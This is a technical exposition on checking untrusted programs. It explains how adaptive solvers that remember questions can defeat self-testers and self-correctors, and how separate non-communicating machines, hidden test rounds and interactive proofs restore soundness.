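A single question from the self-corrector gives the solver no information about x. If the modulus is 101, the question 75 is as likely when the user wants f(30) as when the user wants f(2). But Feigenbaum and colleagues note that two questions together may be enough to compute x. For a linear function they always are, because the questions are x + r and r, and their difference is x.

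A solver that can remember one question can exploit this. Suppose the user wants f(30), where f(x) = 7x mod 101, and the self-corrector picks r = 45. It first asks about 45, and the solver correctly answers 12. The self-corrector then asks about 75. The right answer is 20, which would give 20 − 12 = 8, the correct value of f(30). But the solver subtracts 45 from 75 to recover the input 30, and answers 21. The self-corrector therefore records the wrong value, 21 − 12 = 9.

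The next round uses a different r, but the solver again adds 1 to its second answer, so the difference is again 9. After 21 rounds there are 21 votes for 9 and none for 8. With a fixed solver at this error rate, a wrong value wins about once in a million runs, but with this adaptive solver it wins every time. Extra rounds only make the wrong value look better supported.

The solver could add 1 to every second answer without working out x. But if it works out x, it can give a wrong value for 30 and right values for nearly everything else, so a user who verifies a few other results will probably find nothing wrong.

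Asking the two questions in random order does not prevent this. The second question minus the first is either 30 or −30, which is 71 modulo 101. The solver adds 1 to its second answer in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second, and the self-corrector gets 9 either way. The only side effect is that the self-corrector also gets f(71) wrong, computing 92 instead of 93.

Shuffling the questions from all 21 rounds together doesn't stop the solver if the modulus is large. Unrelated pairs of questions then almost never have the same difference, so the solver can wait for a difference to repeat. The repeat reveals x, up to sign, as soon as the second pair is complete. The solver can then change the later answer in every pair except the first, so at most one of the 21 rounds is correct.

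The faulty step in the proof is the claim that the answer to x + r is wrong with probability ε because x + r is uniform. For a fixed solver, whether the answer is wrong depends only on the question, so a uniformly random question gets a wrong answer with probability exactly ε. This adaptive solver's answer to 75 also depends on whether it was asked 45 before. Its error rate on isolated questions is zero, yet every round of the self-corrector fails.

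Lipton's reduction for polynomials has the same weakness, because the solver can compute x from the first two questions, x + r and x + 2r, as 2(x + r) − (x + 2r). For a polynomial of degree 2, the solver therefore knows x before it chooses its answer to the third question. Some reductions choose later questions based on earlier answers, so even a single question may reveal x. Feigenbaum and colleagues only require the questions to hide x when all the answers are right, so a solver may be able to get a question that reveals x by answering an earlier one wrongly.

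All of these attacks require one solver to see at least two related questions, and sending the questions to separate copies that cannot communicate would prevent that.

### Good answers during the test, bad ones afterwards

A much simpler solver can defeat the self-tester just by counting questions. Suppose the user runs the linearity test 600 times, which takes 1,800 questions. A fixed solver that differs from every linear function on more than 5% of the inputs fails each test with probability above 0.025, so it passes all 600 with probability below 0.975⁶⁰⁰, or less than one in three million. A solver that answers the first 1,800 questions correctly and all later ones wrongly is certain to pass.

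The 600 tests measured how the solver answered during the test. To use the result afterwards, the user has to assume that the error rate ε is still the same when the self-corrector runs. This holds automatically for a fixed solver, because ε is the fraction of wrong entries in one table. A solver that changes has no single ε, and here it was 0 for the first 1,800 questions and 1 from then on. This can happen without bad intent, since a supplier may replace the program with a faulty new version after the user has tested the old one.

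A user might keep testing and mix the tests with the questions that matter. This works against a solver that changes at some fixed time, because later tests will begin to fail. It does not work if the solver can tell the two kinds of question apart, which it often can here. In a linearity test, the third question is the sum of the first two. In self-correction, the questions come in pairs, and all the pairs for the same x have the same difference.

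### A different linear function for each test

A solver can answer consistently within every test and still not compute any single linear function. Suppose that for each test the solver picks a new random multiplier c and answers cx, cy and c(x + y) modulo 101. On the inputs 30, 45 and 75 with c = 7, it answers 8, 12 and 20, and 8 + 12 = 20. On the inputs 10, 20 and 30 with c = 60, it answers 95, 89 and 83, and 95 + 89 = 184, which is 83 modulo 101. The solver passes both tests, but its answer to 30 was 8 in the first and 83 in the second. In any given test, that answer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100.

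*Testing Linearity against Non-Signaling Strategies* (Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar, 2018) uses a solver of this type, with one-bit answers, as its first example. The solver passes the linearity test with probability 1, but the test's conclusion fails. The proof compares answers from different tests when it cancels P(y + z), and a solver with a new multiplier each time may answer y + z differently in each test.

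If the solver also used a new multiplier in each round of self-correction, the user would notice, because the 21 rounds would give 21 random multiples of x and no answer would be clearly the most common. The neighbor test would also usually catch a multiplier other than 7. But a solver that can recognize the pattern of the questions can use random multipliers in linearity tests, 7 in neighbor tests, and the shifted answers that lead to 9 when the user is computing f(30).

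Chiesa and colleagues describe two extremes. A fixed function that passes the linearity test with probability 1 is linear by definition, but they write that "no interesting conclusion is possible" when a solver's answers may depend arbitrarily on all the questions.

They mainly study an intermediate case, the no-signaling solver. Its answers to several questions may be correlated, but the distribution of its answers to any subset of questions must depend only on the questions in that subset. The solver with random multipliers satisfies this condition, since it draws a linear function at random and answers from it. One might guess that every no-signaling solver that always passes the test works this way.

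The guess is wrong, and Chiesa and colleagues give a counterexample with one-bit answers. When the questions x, y and x + y are distinct and nonzero, the solver answers (0, 0, 0) with probability 1/7, and (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with probability 2/7 each. All four pass the test, and each question gets the answer 1 with probability 4/7. But for four-bit inputs, a linear function equals 1 on at most 8 of the 15 nonzero inputs, and 8/15 is less than 4/7. A solver that chooses randomly among linear functions therefore can't answer 1 this often, and the gap is wider for longer inputs.

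Chiesa and colleagues prove that the answers can still be written as a weighted average over linear functions if some weights can be negative. The self-corrector is also still partly useful. *Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality* (2020) considers no-signaling solvers that take lists of inputs as questions. If such a solver passes the linearity test with probability at least 1 − ε, then the corrected answers for X and Y sum to the corrected answer for X + Y with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This shows that the corrected answers are consistent with each other, but not that they come from one linear function.

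### Solvers that can change only a few answers

One can also limit how many answers an adaptive solver can change. Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma (2021), in *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*, start with a fixed table of answers and let an adversary alter up to t entries after each question. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) describes the changing answers as a sequence of tables, one for each question. The solver is fixed if all the tables are the same, and fully adaptive if there is no limit on how much each table can differ from the next.

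Kalemaj and colleagues mostly study erasures, which replace an entry with a blank, but some of their results also hold when the adversary puts in a false value. An adversary who can change one entry per question can defeat the original linearity test. After the verifier asks about x and y, the adversary replaces the entry at x + y with the sum of the two answers, so every test passes, whatever the table first contained.

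The improved test, for functions with one-bit values, makes it hard for an adversary to guess which entry to change. It queries the function on a reserve of random inputs, then on the sum of a random subset of the reserve with an even number of members. A reserve of 40 inputs allows about 550 billion such sums. An adversary that changes 1,000 entries after each query has changed only 40,000 by the time the reserve is complete, so it has almost no chance of having changed the right one. The subsets have to be even because sums of odd size never expose some functions that are far from linear, such as one that returns the first bit of its input, flipped.

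The number of questions has to grow with log t. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) gives a simpler test that needs only on the order of 1/ε or log t questions, whichever is larger, even if the adversary can save unused changes for later. But Kalemaj and colleagues show that some limit on t is essential. If the adversary can alter the entries at all sums of earlier questions, no test can tell a random linear function from a completely random one. When a question is the sum of earlier ones, a fully adaptive solver can add up its earlier answers without preparing these entries in advance.

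Linearity is a favorable case because a function that is far from linear breaks the rule in very many places. But a list of numbers can be far from sorted even though each number is out of order with only one other. When the verifier asks about one number in such a pair, the adversary erases the other. Kalemaj and colleagues prove that no test for sortedness works in general against an adversary that can erase one entry per question, however many questions the verifier asks.

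### Independent noise and dependence on other questions

A solver can give different answers to the same question even if its answers don't depend on other questions. Suppose that each time it receives a question q, it uses fresh randomness and answers wrongly with probability p(q), and that the average of p(q) over all inputs is ε. This solver is not fixed, and an AI model that samples its answers might behave this way.

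The self-corrector's bound holds unchanged for this solver. The questions x + r and r are each uniform, so each answer is wrong with probability ε, and a round fails with probability at most 2ε. The rounds are independent because the verifier and the solver both make new random choices in each one. With ε = 0.05, the majority of 21 rounds is therefore wrong at most about 1.4 times in a million.

Fresh noise is also harmless for a more general reason. As long as no question comes up twice, the solver's answers have exactly the same distribution as answers from a table whose entries were filled in independently at random beforehand, so the results about fixed tables apply. If a question does come up twice, fresh noise helps the user, because a second attempt may succeed where a fixed wrong entry would fail again.

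Randomness that the solver shares between calls is more dangerous. A program might toss a biased coin at the start of each session and, with probability 5%, multiply by 8 instead of 7 for the whole session. A single question in a new session still gets a wrong answer with probability at most 5%. But in a bad session every round for x = 30 gives 38, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time, about 37,000 times as often as with independent errors. Because the program is a fixed solver within a session, a neighbor test in the same session would catch the wrong multiplier at once. A test in an earlier session would reveal nothing about it.

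The self-corrector can tolerate more than fresh noise, because taking a majority does not require independent rounds. Each round only has to fail with probability at most 2ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds. So the solver could be given x, store every previous value of r, and switch to a new table before each round, with a different 5% of its entries wrong. The round still fails with probability at most 10%, as long as the table is fixed before the self-corrector picks the next r and both answers come from it. The solver that turned 8 into 9 broke this condition by choosing its second answer after seeing both questions.

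The linearity test, however, is unreliable when the table changes between tests. The solver with random multipliers also writes a new table before each test and answers all three questions from it. Each table is perfectly linear, so the solver passes every test, but the self-corrector has no single linear function to recover. The self-corrector needs each table to stay the same for two questions and every table to be close to the same function f. To establish that closeness by testing, the user needs the table to stay the same through all the tests and until the self-corrector has finished.

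## Checking programs that remember earlier questions

In *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989), Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld extended program checking to programs whose answers may depend on earlier questions. They called a checker for such programs an adaptive checker, and used several copies of the program running on machines that cannot interact. They also considered users who want an answer from a program without revealing their input to it.

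Each copy may remember every question the user has asked it. After copy j receives the questions q₁, …, qᵢ, its latest answer is Aⱼ(q₁, …, qᵢ), which does not depend on the questions put to other copies. The copies may follow different rules, and these rules may be coordinated before the questioning begins, including through a shared list of random numbers. The two conditions on a checker stay the same, except that the checker must now catch a wrong answer whatever rule each copy follows.

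The user still has to assume that the machines are separate. But the user can help ensure this, for example by running them in different buildings without a network, whereas nobody can tell from a program's answers whether it keeps a record. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* attributes the extra power of proofs with several provers to another use of separation, in which the verifier uses one prover's answers to check that another's do not depend on earlier questions.

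### One question for each machine

In the earlier example, the user wants f(30) for f(x) = 7x mod 101, and the self-corrector asks about 45 and 75. A single solver that receives both questions could recover the input by subtraction, since 75 - 45 = 30. If the user instead sends 45 to machine A and 75 to machine B, neither number alone gives any information about the input.

More rounds do not change this. Each round uses a new r, so after 21 rounds A and B each have a record of 21 independent, uniformly random numbers. Neither record depends on x, although the two together would reveal it.

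Suppose somebody tells both machines that the user wants f(30). Machine B can still make every round come out as 9 instead of 8 by adding 1 to all its answers, but then it is wrong on every question, and a test on a few random inputs will expose it. The single solver could be wrong about 30 and right about nearly everything else, but a separate machine has to give wrong answers to random questions, and it can't do that often without raising its overall error rate.

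The same division works for a checker that runs the program on the user's own input. Kompella and Adleman's checker for modular exponentiation uses the identity aᵇ · aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. It first tests whether the program is right for at least 5/6 of the exponents. Then it picks a random f and compares P(b) · P(f) with P(b + f), where P(b) is the program's answer for exponent b. If P(b) is wrong and the other two answers are right, the two values differ.

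An adaptive program can pass by, for example, tripling the correct value of aᵇ and later tripling the correct answer for b + f. With three machines, the user sends b to the first, f to the second and b + f to the third. If the modulus m is prime and exponents wrap around at m − 1, the second and third machines each receive a uniformly random exponent. If each answers correctly for 5/6 of exponents, both are right in at least 2/3 of rounds, and the user catches a wrong value of aᵇ in every one of those rounds.

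### Memory within one machine

Even when the machines are separated, each keeps a record of its own earlier questions, so its answer to the tenth may depend on the first nine. Such a machine has no single error rate, but we can define its average error ε as the expected fraction of wrong answers over a session of N uniformly random questions. For a fixed solver, ε is the ordinary error rate.

How reliable is the majority vote if all the user knows is that each machine's average error is at most ε? A direct calculation gives an answer. Let W be the number of rounds, out of N, that produce a wrong value. A round can go wrong only if A or B answers wrongly, so the expected value of W is at most 2εN. This step needs no independence between rounds or between machines. The vote can go wrong only if at least half of the rounds do. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative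 can be much larger than its average, and here it gives

Pr[W ≥ N/2] ≤ 2εN / (N/2) = 4ε.

With ε = 0.05, the majority is wrong at most 20% of the time. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With a fixed solver that has the same error rate, 21 rounds reduce the risk to about one in a million. To guarantee that level of risk from this bound alone, a user needs machines that err at most once in four million questions.

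The bound is nearly tight, because the machines can concentrate their errors in the same sessions. Suppose they use shared random numbers to mark 19% of sessions as bad. In a good session, both machines answer everything correctly. In a bad one, one machine shifts its answers in rounds 1 to 6 and the other in rounds 7 to 11, with their roles decided at random beforehand. If A lowers its answers by 1 and B raises its by 1, all eleven of these rounds, a majority of the 21, give 9 for the user's f(30). Each machine is wrong on average about 5% of the time, as the bound requires, but the user gets a wrong result in 19% of sessions.

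Using a new machine for each of the 42 questions would remove the memory but would not prevent this attack. The plan can assign each machine its round in advance, and the shared random numbers still determine which sessions are bad. The fixed-solver bound holds again if each machine's error probability is at most ε in every round, for any earlier history and any values of the shared numbers.

Lipton's method of correcting a polynomial of degree d requires d + 1 machines, one for each point on the random line. By the same calculation, the risk is at most 2(d + 1)ε, or 30% when d = 2 and ε = 0.05.

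### Tests that look like real questions

The user can learn little about today's session from an average error over many sessions. The user has to test the machines during the session, without letting them tell the tests from the real questions. A single solver could tell them apart by looking for pairs of questions with the same difference.

Using separate machines removes this clue. Suppose the user has a stock of random inputs whose right answers are known, perhaps from a slow but reliable computation. The user prepares 100 rounds and secretly picks 21 of them for self-correction. In the other 79, each machine gets a question from the stock. Each machine therefore receives 100 independent uniform numbers, and nothing in its own record depends on which rounds are for self-correction. The user must use each stock question only once, because a machine that sees one again can tell that it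 is probably a test.

If the user discards the session whenever a test answer is wrong, saving up errors no longer works. For the majority to be wrong, at least 11 of the 21 real rounds must fail, so one of the machines must answer wrongly in at least six of them. It must also avoid every test. Suppose machine A gives exactly six wrong answers. It has to place them without knowing which rounds are real, so they all land in real rounds with probability

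21/100 · 20/99 · 19/98 · 18/97 · 17/96 · 16/95,

or about 1 in 22,000. More wrong answers only make it less likely that they all miss the tests. Allowing for both machines, the user accepts a wrong result less than once in 10,000 sessions. With 379 tests instead of 79, the figure is about 2 in a hundred million.

This calculation assumes nothing about ε. It covers machines that remember earlier questions, share random numbers or have access to x, as long as they can't exchange messages and can't distinguish test rounds from other rounds.

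It does require nearly perfect machines, though. If the user allows no errors, two harmless machines with random faults on 5% of inputs would both pass 79 test rounds only about 3 times in 10,000. Tolerating such faults requires a longer session. Suppose 101 of 1,000 rounds are real, and the user accepts up to 90 wrong answers from each machine in the 899 test rounds. A machine with a 5% error rate gives about 45, so it is very unlikely to be rejected. For the majority to be wrong, one machine must answer wrongly in at least 26 of the real rounds while giving no more than 90 wrong test answers. By a standard bound for random samples, the chance that either machine does this is below one in a thousand, and that chance falls exponentially if the user lengthens the session in proportion.

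The known answers are hard to obtain, because a user who could compute them quickly for any input would not need the program. A user can build a stock of them by doing the slow computation in advance, before knowing which input will matter. For some functions, the user can also generate a random question and its answer together, even though answering a given question is slow.

### Keeping the input private

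A user may have their own reasons for hiding x. The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) gives the example of investors who would rather not tell a market-analysis service what they are interested in. Abadi and colleagues formalized the problem in 1989. In their instance-hiding scheme, the user disguises a private input x by using random bits r to compute a question y = E(x, r), then sends y to the machine. The machine returns f(y), and the user decodes this answer by computing D(x, r, f(y)), which equals f(x). The machine should not be able to work out x from y.

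For a linear function f, x + r hides x, but the user also needs f(r) to decode the answer. Asking the same machine for f(r) would reveal x. A second machine can supply it, and since neither machine gets any information about x, the privacy doesn't depend on their honesty or on limits to their computing power. The user must also never ask about x itself. The self-corrector already meets this requirement, but the exponentiation checker sends the user's exponent b to one of its machines.

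Polynomials extend the method to any yes-or-no function of n bits, because every such function agrees on bits with a polynomial of degree at most n. The majority of three bits a, b and c, for instance, is ab + bc + ca − 2abc, which has degree 3, so four machines are enough. Suppose the user's bits are (1, 0, 1) and the arithmetic is modulo 7. With the random direction r = (2, 3, 5), the machines receive

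- (3, 3, 6), and answer 0
- (5, 6, 4), and answer 2
- (0, 2, 2), and answer 4
- (2, 5, 0), and answer 3.

The user combines the answers as 4 · 0 − 6 · 2 + 4 · 4 − 3 = 1, which is the majority of 1, 0 and 1. Each machine has received only a uniformly random triple.

The machines in this example can't be programs for majority, because they have to evaluate the polynomial on numbers other than bits, where majority isn't defined. The National Academies' account allows for this by letting the machine compute a different function, closely related to f. For a complicated f, the polynomial may be much harder to compute than f itself. The number of machines also grows with n, so hiding a 100-bit input this way may take 101 of them. Any two machines that share their queries can recover the whole input, since two points determine the line and the input is its starting point.

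### Checkers that need only one solver

In some checkers, the verifier collects enough answers to tell by itself whether the program is right, so it doesn't need separate machines. *Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* (Rubinfeld, 1996) checks multiplication by asking the program to multiply a by the last bit of b, then by the last two bits, and so on. To check 13 × 11, where 11 is 1011 in binary, the verifier asks for 13 × 1, 13 × 3, 13 × 3 and 13 × 11. The right answers are 13, 39, 39 and 143. Each new answer must equal the previous one if the new bit is 0, or exceed it by 13 times the right power of 2 if the new bit is 1. Here the increases are 26, 0 and 104.

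Suppose the program answers 144. To make the last step consistent, it has to return 40 for the step before, then 40 again, then 14. But the verifier already has the correct value of 13 × 1, which is 13. One of the comparisons must therefore fail, however the program chooses its answers and whatever it remembers. The verifier makes no random choices that the program could guess, and its only precaution is to store each answer and use the stored value in every comparison.

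Richard Karp pointed out to Rubinfeld that the same technique works for every problem a computer can solve by filling in a table of smaller cases. One example is finding the length of the longest common subsequence of two strings, which is the longest sequence of letters that occurs in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. The verifier asks for this length for every pair of endings of the two strings. If both endings start with the same letter, the right value is one more than the value with that letter removed from both. Otherwise it is the larger of the two values with the first letter removed from one ending or the other. If any entries are wrong, a wrong entry for the shortest pair of endings depends only on right ones, so comparing it with them exposes the error. The verifier has written down the whole table, so it no longer matters whether the solver would give the same answers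 again. However, this takes 10,000 questions for two strings of 100 letters.

Other checkers use only a few questions and survive because each one hides its purpose. Rubinfeld's checker for parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, has this property after a small change. On a parallel computer, the time needed to compute parity grows with the length of the string, while the checker's own work hardly grows at all. Let the user's string have n bits, of which l are ones. After the program has given its answer, the checker asks two kinds of question about strings of 2n bits:

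- For a test, it picks a random number j between 0 and 2n, and scrambles a string with j ones. It knows the right answer.
- For a comparison, it picks a random j between 0 and n, adds j ones and n − j zeros to the user's string, and scrambles the result. The answer, corrected for the j extra ones, should match the program's original answer.

Rubinfeld's proof assumes that the program's errors on tests and comparisons come from one fixed table. If the checker sent the tests and comparisons in separate batches, an adaptive program with a wrong original answer could answer every test correctly and every comparison incorrectly. Suppose instead that the checker tosses a secret coin before each question to decide which kind to send. A program whose original answer was wrong must then give the right parity to pass a test and the wrong parity to pass a comparison.

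The only clue is the number of ones. A comparison always has between l and l + n ones, so a string outside this range must be a test, and slightly under half of the tests fall outside it. Inside the range, a comparison is more likely. The program's best strategy therefore passes with probability

½ + ½ · n/(2n + 1),

which is less than 3/4. Earlier questions are no help, because the coin, j and the scrambling are new each time. After 50 questions a wrong answer survives with probability below one in a million, even against a single program that remembers everything.

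Checkers built from ordinary interactive proofs form a much larger group. These proofs are already sound against a prover that remembers earlier questions, so the only further requirement is that the honest prover can do its part using correct answers to the problem being checked. The verifier then does the rest of the honest prover's work, sends the solver only instances of that problem, and holds the solver to its first answer.

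One problem of this kind is computing the permanent of a square matrix. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. It has the same terms as the determinant but without the minus signs, and is believed to be far harder to compute. In the interactive proof by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, the honest prover needs only correct values of permanents, so a program for the permanent can take its place.

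The complete problems for PSPACE have such checkers for the same reason. Arvind and Torán add the complete problems for PP and MODₖP, two classes that concern counting solutions. In a PP problem, the task is to decide whether more than half of all candidates are solutions. In a MODₖP problem, it is to decide whether the number of solutions is not divisible by k.

Arvind and Torán's own checkers are for problems about permutation groups, which are sets of rearrangements closed under combining and undoing them. The main problem is whether two groups share any rearrangement other than the one that leaves everything in place. If the program answers yes, the checker uses its further answers to construct a common rearrangement, then checks directly that it belongs to both groups. If the program answers no, the checker runs a two-round interactive proof. Arvind and Torán call these checkers "nonadaptive",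 meaning that the checker, not the program, chooses all of its questions before it reads any answers. A program that receives the whole batch can still make each answer depend on the other questions, but it gains nothing by this, because it cannot produce a common rearrangement where none exists, and the proof for "no" answers is sound against any prover.

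## How much power the fixed-solver assumption adds

One measure of what the fixed-solver assumption adds is the gap between PSPACE, the class a verifier can check with one adaptive prover, and NEXP, the class it can check with a table of answers written in advance. One can also ask whether any problem has a checker that works only because the program is fixed.

### Why an adaptive prover stops at PSPACE

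An adaptive prover can't convince the verifier of anything outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best strategy. The computer treats the conversation as a game, picking the answer with the highest chance of acceptance on the prover's turns and averaging over the coin tosses on the verifier's turns. It only has to store one line of play at a time. The claim is true if the best strategy succeeds with probability at least 2/3 and false if it succeeds with probability at most 1/3.

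The same calculation gives the wrong result for a fixed table, because the computer would choose the best answer to a question separately in each line of play where the question comes up. In the alibi example, it would choose "home" for eight o'clock when the detective asks about that hour first, and "office" when she asks about it second. It would calculate that the suspect always passes, although no written alibi passes more than two thirds of the time.

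To find the best table, the computer has to choose all the entries together. Fortnow and colleagues show that this problem is in NEXP. The table is exponentially long, and a computer can check it in exponential time by running the verifier on every sequence of coin tosses and counting how often it accepts.

### Checking a sum one variable at a time

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan's proof for the permanent uses a method that Adi Shamir extended to all of PSPACE. Babai and colleagues describe a variant that checks a sum over all 0-or-1 values of m variables, which has 2ᵐ terms, in a conversation of only m rounds.

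For the formula "x₁ or x₂", the polynomial h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its values over the four possible assignments add up to 3, the number of satisfying assignments. Suppose the prover claims there are 4, and the arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over x₂ alone, as a polynomial in x₁. The right answer is x₁ + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it sends 2x₁ + 1.
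2. The verifier picks a random value for x₁, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 11, but the right value is 6.
3. The verifier asks for h(5, x₂) as a polynomial in x₂. The right answer is 5 − 4x₂. The prover now needs a total of 11, so it sends x₂ + 5.
4. The verifier picks a random value for x₂, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 8. The verifier computes h(5, 3) itself, gets −7 and rejects.

After one false claim, the prover has to keep making false claims about polynomials with fewer and fewer variables, until the verifier can compute the value itself. The prover avoids being caught only if one of the random numbers is a point where its polynomial agrees with the correct one. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so in this example the chance is at most 2/101. For a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each and random values chosen from N numbers, the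 chance is at most dm/N. With 100 variables, degree 10 and a trillion numbers, that is at most one in a billion.

The prover commits to each polynomial before learning the random number used to test it, so a record of earlier rounds does not help the prover cheat.

### What the table adds

For a NEXP problem, the verifier can't compute the last value by itself, because the polynomial depends on an exponentially long solution. Babai and colleagues put that solution in the table. In their version it is a list of 2ˢ bits that must satisfy exponentially many rules, each involving three of the bits. The honest table extends the list to a multilinear polynomial, in which no variable has a power above 1, and contains its values on a much larger grid of points. The verifier then does three things:

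1. It tests the table along random lines parallel to the axes, to establish that the entries are close to some multilinear polynomial.
2. It uses the method above to check a sum that is zero exactly when every rule holds.
3. For the final value, it reads three entries from the table and does the rest of the arithmetic itself.

The first step concerns the whole table, and the third relies on three of its entries. An adaptive solver can answer the line tests from any multilinear polynomial. By the third step it has seen the random values, so it can look for three entries that make the last equation hold. In a fixed table, those entries were set before the verifier chose where to look.

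Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. NEXP is known to contain problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so a verifier with a fixed table can confirm answers to problems that it provably could not solve alone, at least without coin tosses. Babai and colleagues point out that showing the same for a single adaptive prover would require proving that P and PSPACE differ.

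### Two provers in place of a table

Two provers that cannot communicate are as powerful as a fixed table of answers. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions. It then asks the second prover one of those questions, chosen at random, and rejects if the two answers differ. The second prover receives only one question, so it cannot adapt to earlier ones, and its possible answers form a fixed table.

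Suppose the suspect in the alibi example has a friend who claims to have been with him all evening, and the detective questions the friend in another room. The two have agreed to say "home" for seven and eight o'clock and "office" for nine. If the detective asks the suspect about seven and eight, which happens a third of the time, the suspect has to change the agreed answer for one of them. The friend contradicts the suspect if the detective asks the friend about that hour, which happens half the time. So the pair fails with probability 1/6 and passes with probability 5/6, which is better for them than a written alibi but worse than the suspect improvising alone.

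Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prove a bound for the general case. Suppose that the verifier asks at most q questions and that no fixed table can make it accept a false claim with probability above ε₀. Then two provers can make it accept with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε₀)/q.

To prove this, let F be the table of the second prover's answers, and let b be the probability that at least one of the first prover's answers differs from F.

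- If the first prover never departs from F, the run goes exactly as it would with F answering. The probability that this happens and the verifier accepts is at most ε₀. It is also at most 1 − b, the probability that there is no departure.
- If the first prover does depart from F, the random check lands on such a question with probability at least 1/q. The probability that there is a departure and the verifier still accepts is therefore at most b(1 − 1/q).

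The total is at most min(ε₀, 1 − b) + b(1 − 1/q). For b ≤ 1 − ε₀, this bound is ε₀ + b(1 − 1/q), which increases with b. For larger b, it is 1 − b/q, which decreases with b. The maximum is therefore at b = 1 − ε₀, where the bound equals ε₀ + (1 − ε₀)(1 − 1/q) = 1 − (1 − ε₀)/q.

In the alibi example, ε₀ = 2/3 and q = 2, so the bound is 5/6. Because the suspect and his friend reach it exactly, no better bound holds for every protocol. The proof requires the second prover's answer to depend only on its own question, which a no-signaling solver does not guarantee.

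### What the consistency check costs

For a long protocol the bound is weak. With ε₀ = 1/3 and 100 questions, it is 1 − 1/150, or about 99.3%. To bring the error down to 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, the verifier has to repeat the procedure about 4,150 times and accept only if every run passes. At 101 questions per run, that is about 419,000 in total. If the table were known to be fixed, 26 runs, or 2,600 questions in total, would be enough.

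These figures depend on the assumption that honest provers always pass. Honest provers that failed even 1% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 4,150 runs. Fortnow and colleagues note that every two-prover proof has an equivalent version that always accepts true claims.

The provers may remember earlier runs and, as Babai and colleagues point out, even talk to each other between runs. They need to be separated only during a run, because each run begins with new coin tosses and the bound applies to it whatever they agreed on beforehand.

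The verifier cannot safely save time by doing all the runs at once. Fortnow and colleagues assumed in an early version of their paper that simultaneous runs behave independently, as they do with a single prover. They later found the mistake, withdrew two results that depended on it, and gave an example in which the assumption fails.

Their own method replaces the table using more provers and fewer runs. The verifier puts the provers in random order, asks each question of a new group, and rejects unless the group is unanimous. No prover gets more than one question in a run. Let the table consist of the majority answers of all the provers. If the verifier uses no more than a quarter of the provers, at most two thirds of those remaining can disagree with the majority on the next question. A group of 80 therefore agrees on a minority answer with probability at most (2/3)⁸⁰. With 100 questions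 and 32,000 provers, the chance that any group does so is below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each run is almost as reliable as with a fixed table. About 26 runs are again enough, with 8,000 questions each. This method needs half as many questions as the two-prover method but 16,000 times as many provers.

For checkers, all the honest provers can be copies of the same correct program. Fortnow and colleagues use their conversion to show that a problem has a function-restricted proof exactly when it has a proof with several provers in which the honest provers only answer instances of that problem. A user can therefore run any checker on two separate copies of an adaptive program by adding the two-prover check. The added check never rejects two correct copies, because they always give the same answers.

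### Checkers that depend on a fixed program

The honest table for a NEXP problem contains a solution, and finding one may be harder than deciding whether one exists. A problem in EXP requires no such search, because the table can record the steps of an exponential-time computation that decides the problem. Answering a question such as "what is in memory cell j at step i?" is itself a problem in EXP. If the original problem is complete for EXP, the verifier can translate that question into instances of the original problem and run the program on them. The same method works for "no" answers, because a computer can run the same computation and reverse the result. This is how Babai and colleagues show that every EXP-complete problem has a checker.

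If such a checker were also sound against every adaptive solver, EXP would equal PSPACE. Suppose that C is a checker for an EXP-complete problem L, and that it catches a wrong first answer from any adaptive solver. The verifier from the equivalence theorem, if it stored the solver's first answer, would then give an ordinary interactive proof for L, so L would be in PSPACE. Every problem in EXP can be translated into L in polynomial time, so all of EXP would be in PSPACE, which is already contained in EXP.

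So unless EXP = PSPACE, every checker for an EXP-complete problem depends on the fixed-solver assumption. For each checker, some adaptive solver can make it accept wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. There must be infinitely many because a verifier could store a finite list of exceptions. The solver doesn't need to be able to solve L. If it knows how the checker works, it can follow the best strategy in the game described above, which takes only polynomial memory.

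Blum and Kannan had asked whether every problem with a function-restricted proof also has an ordinary interactive proof. According to Babai and colleagues, this argument essentially shows that the answer is no. That conclusion assumes that PSPACE and EXP differ, which nobody has proved. P and EXP are known to differ, so PSPACE must differ from P, EXP or both.

The fixed-solver assumption also makes self-correction possible for EXP-complete problems, which have no obvious formula like f(x + r) − f(r). Babai and colleagues first extend the yes-or-no answers on n-bit inputs to a multilinear polynomial, whose values the user can compute by running the program on instances of the original problem. A tester checks these values at n³ random points. If the program passes, the user finds the answer at any input from n + 1 points on a random line, as in Lipton's method. The program must stay fixed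 during each check and from the test to the correction.

If a solver's table is simple enough, the solver can remove the problem by sending the verifier a circuit, a network of logic gates that computes any entry in the table. The verifier then runs the circuit itself. Babai and colleagues use this to show that if every problem in EXP had polynomial-size circuits, every "yes" answer in EXP would have a short written proof that a verifier could check using coin tosses. Only problems in PSPACE have proofs of that kind, so EXP would equal PSPACE. If the two classes differ, then some tables for EXP problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

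### One honest program among several

If a problem has a checker, a fixed table can prove both its "yes" and its "no" answers. As Hirahara notes, the problem is therefore in both NEXP and coNEXP, the class of complements of NEXP problems. So unless those two classes are equal, NEXP-complete problems have no checkers, even though a fixed table can prove their "yes" answers.

A user can do more if at least one of several programs is known to be correct. Hirahara calls a procedure for this situation a selector. It receives an input and two programs, at least one of which is right on every input, and must compute the right answer in polynomial time with probability at least 2/3. If the programs agree, their answer is right, so the selector only has to decide between them when they disagree.

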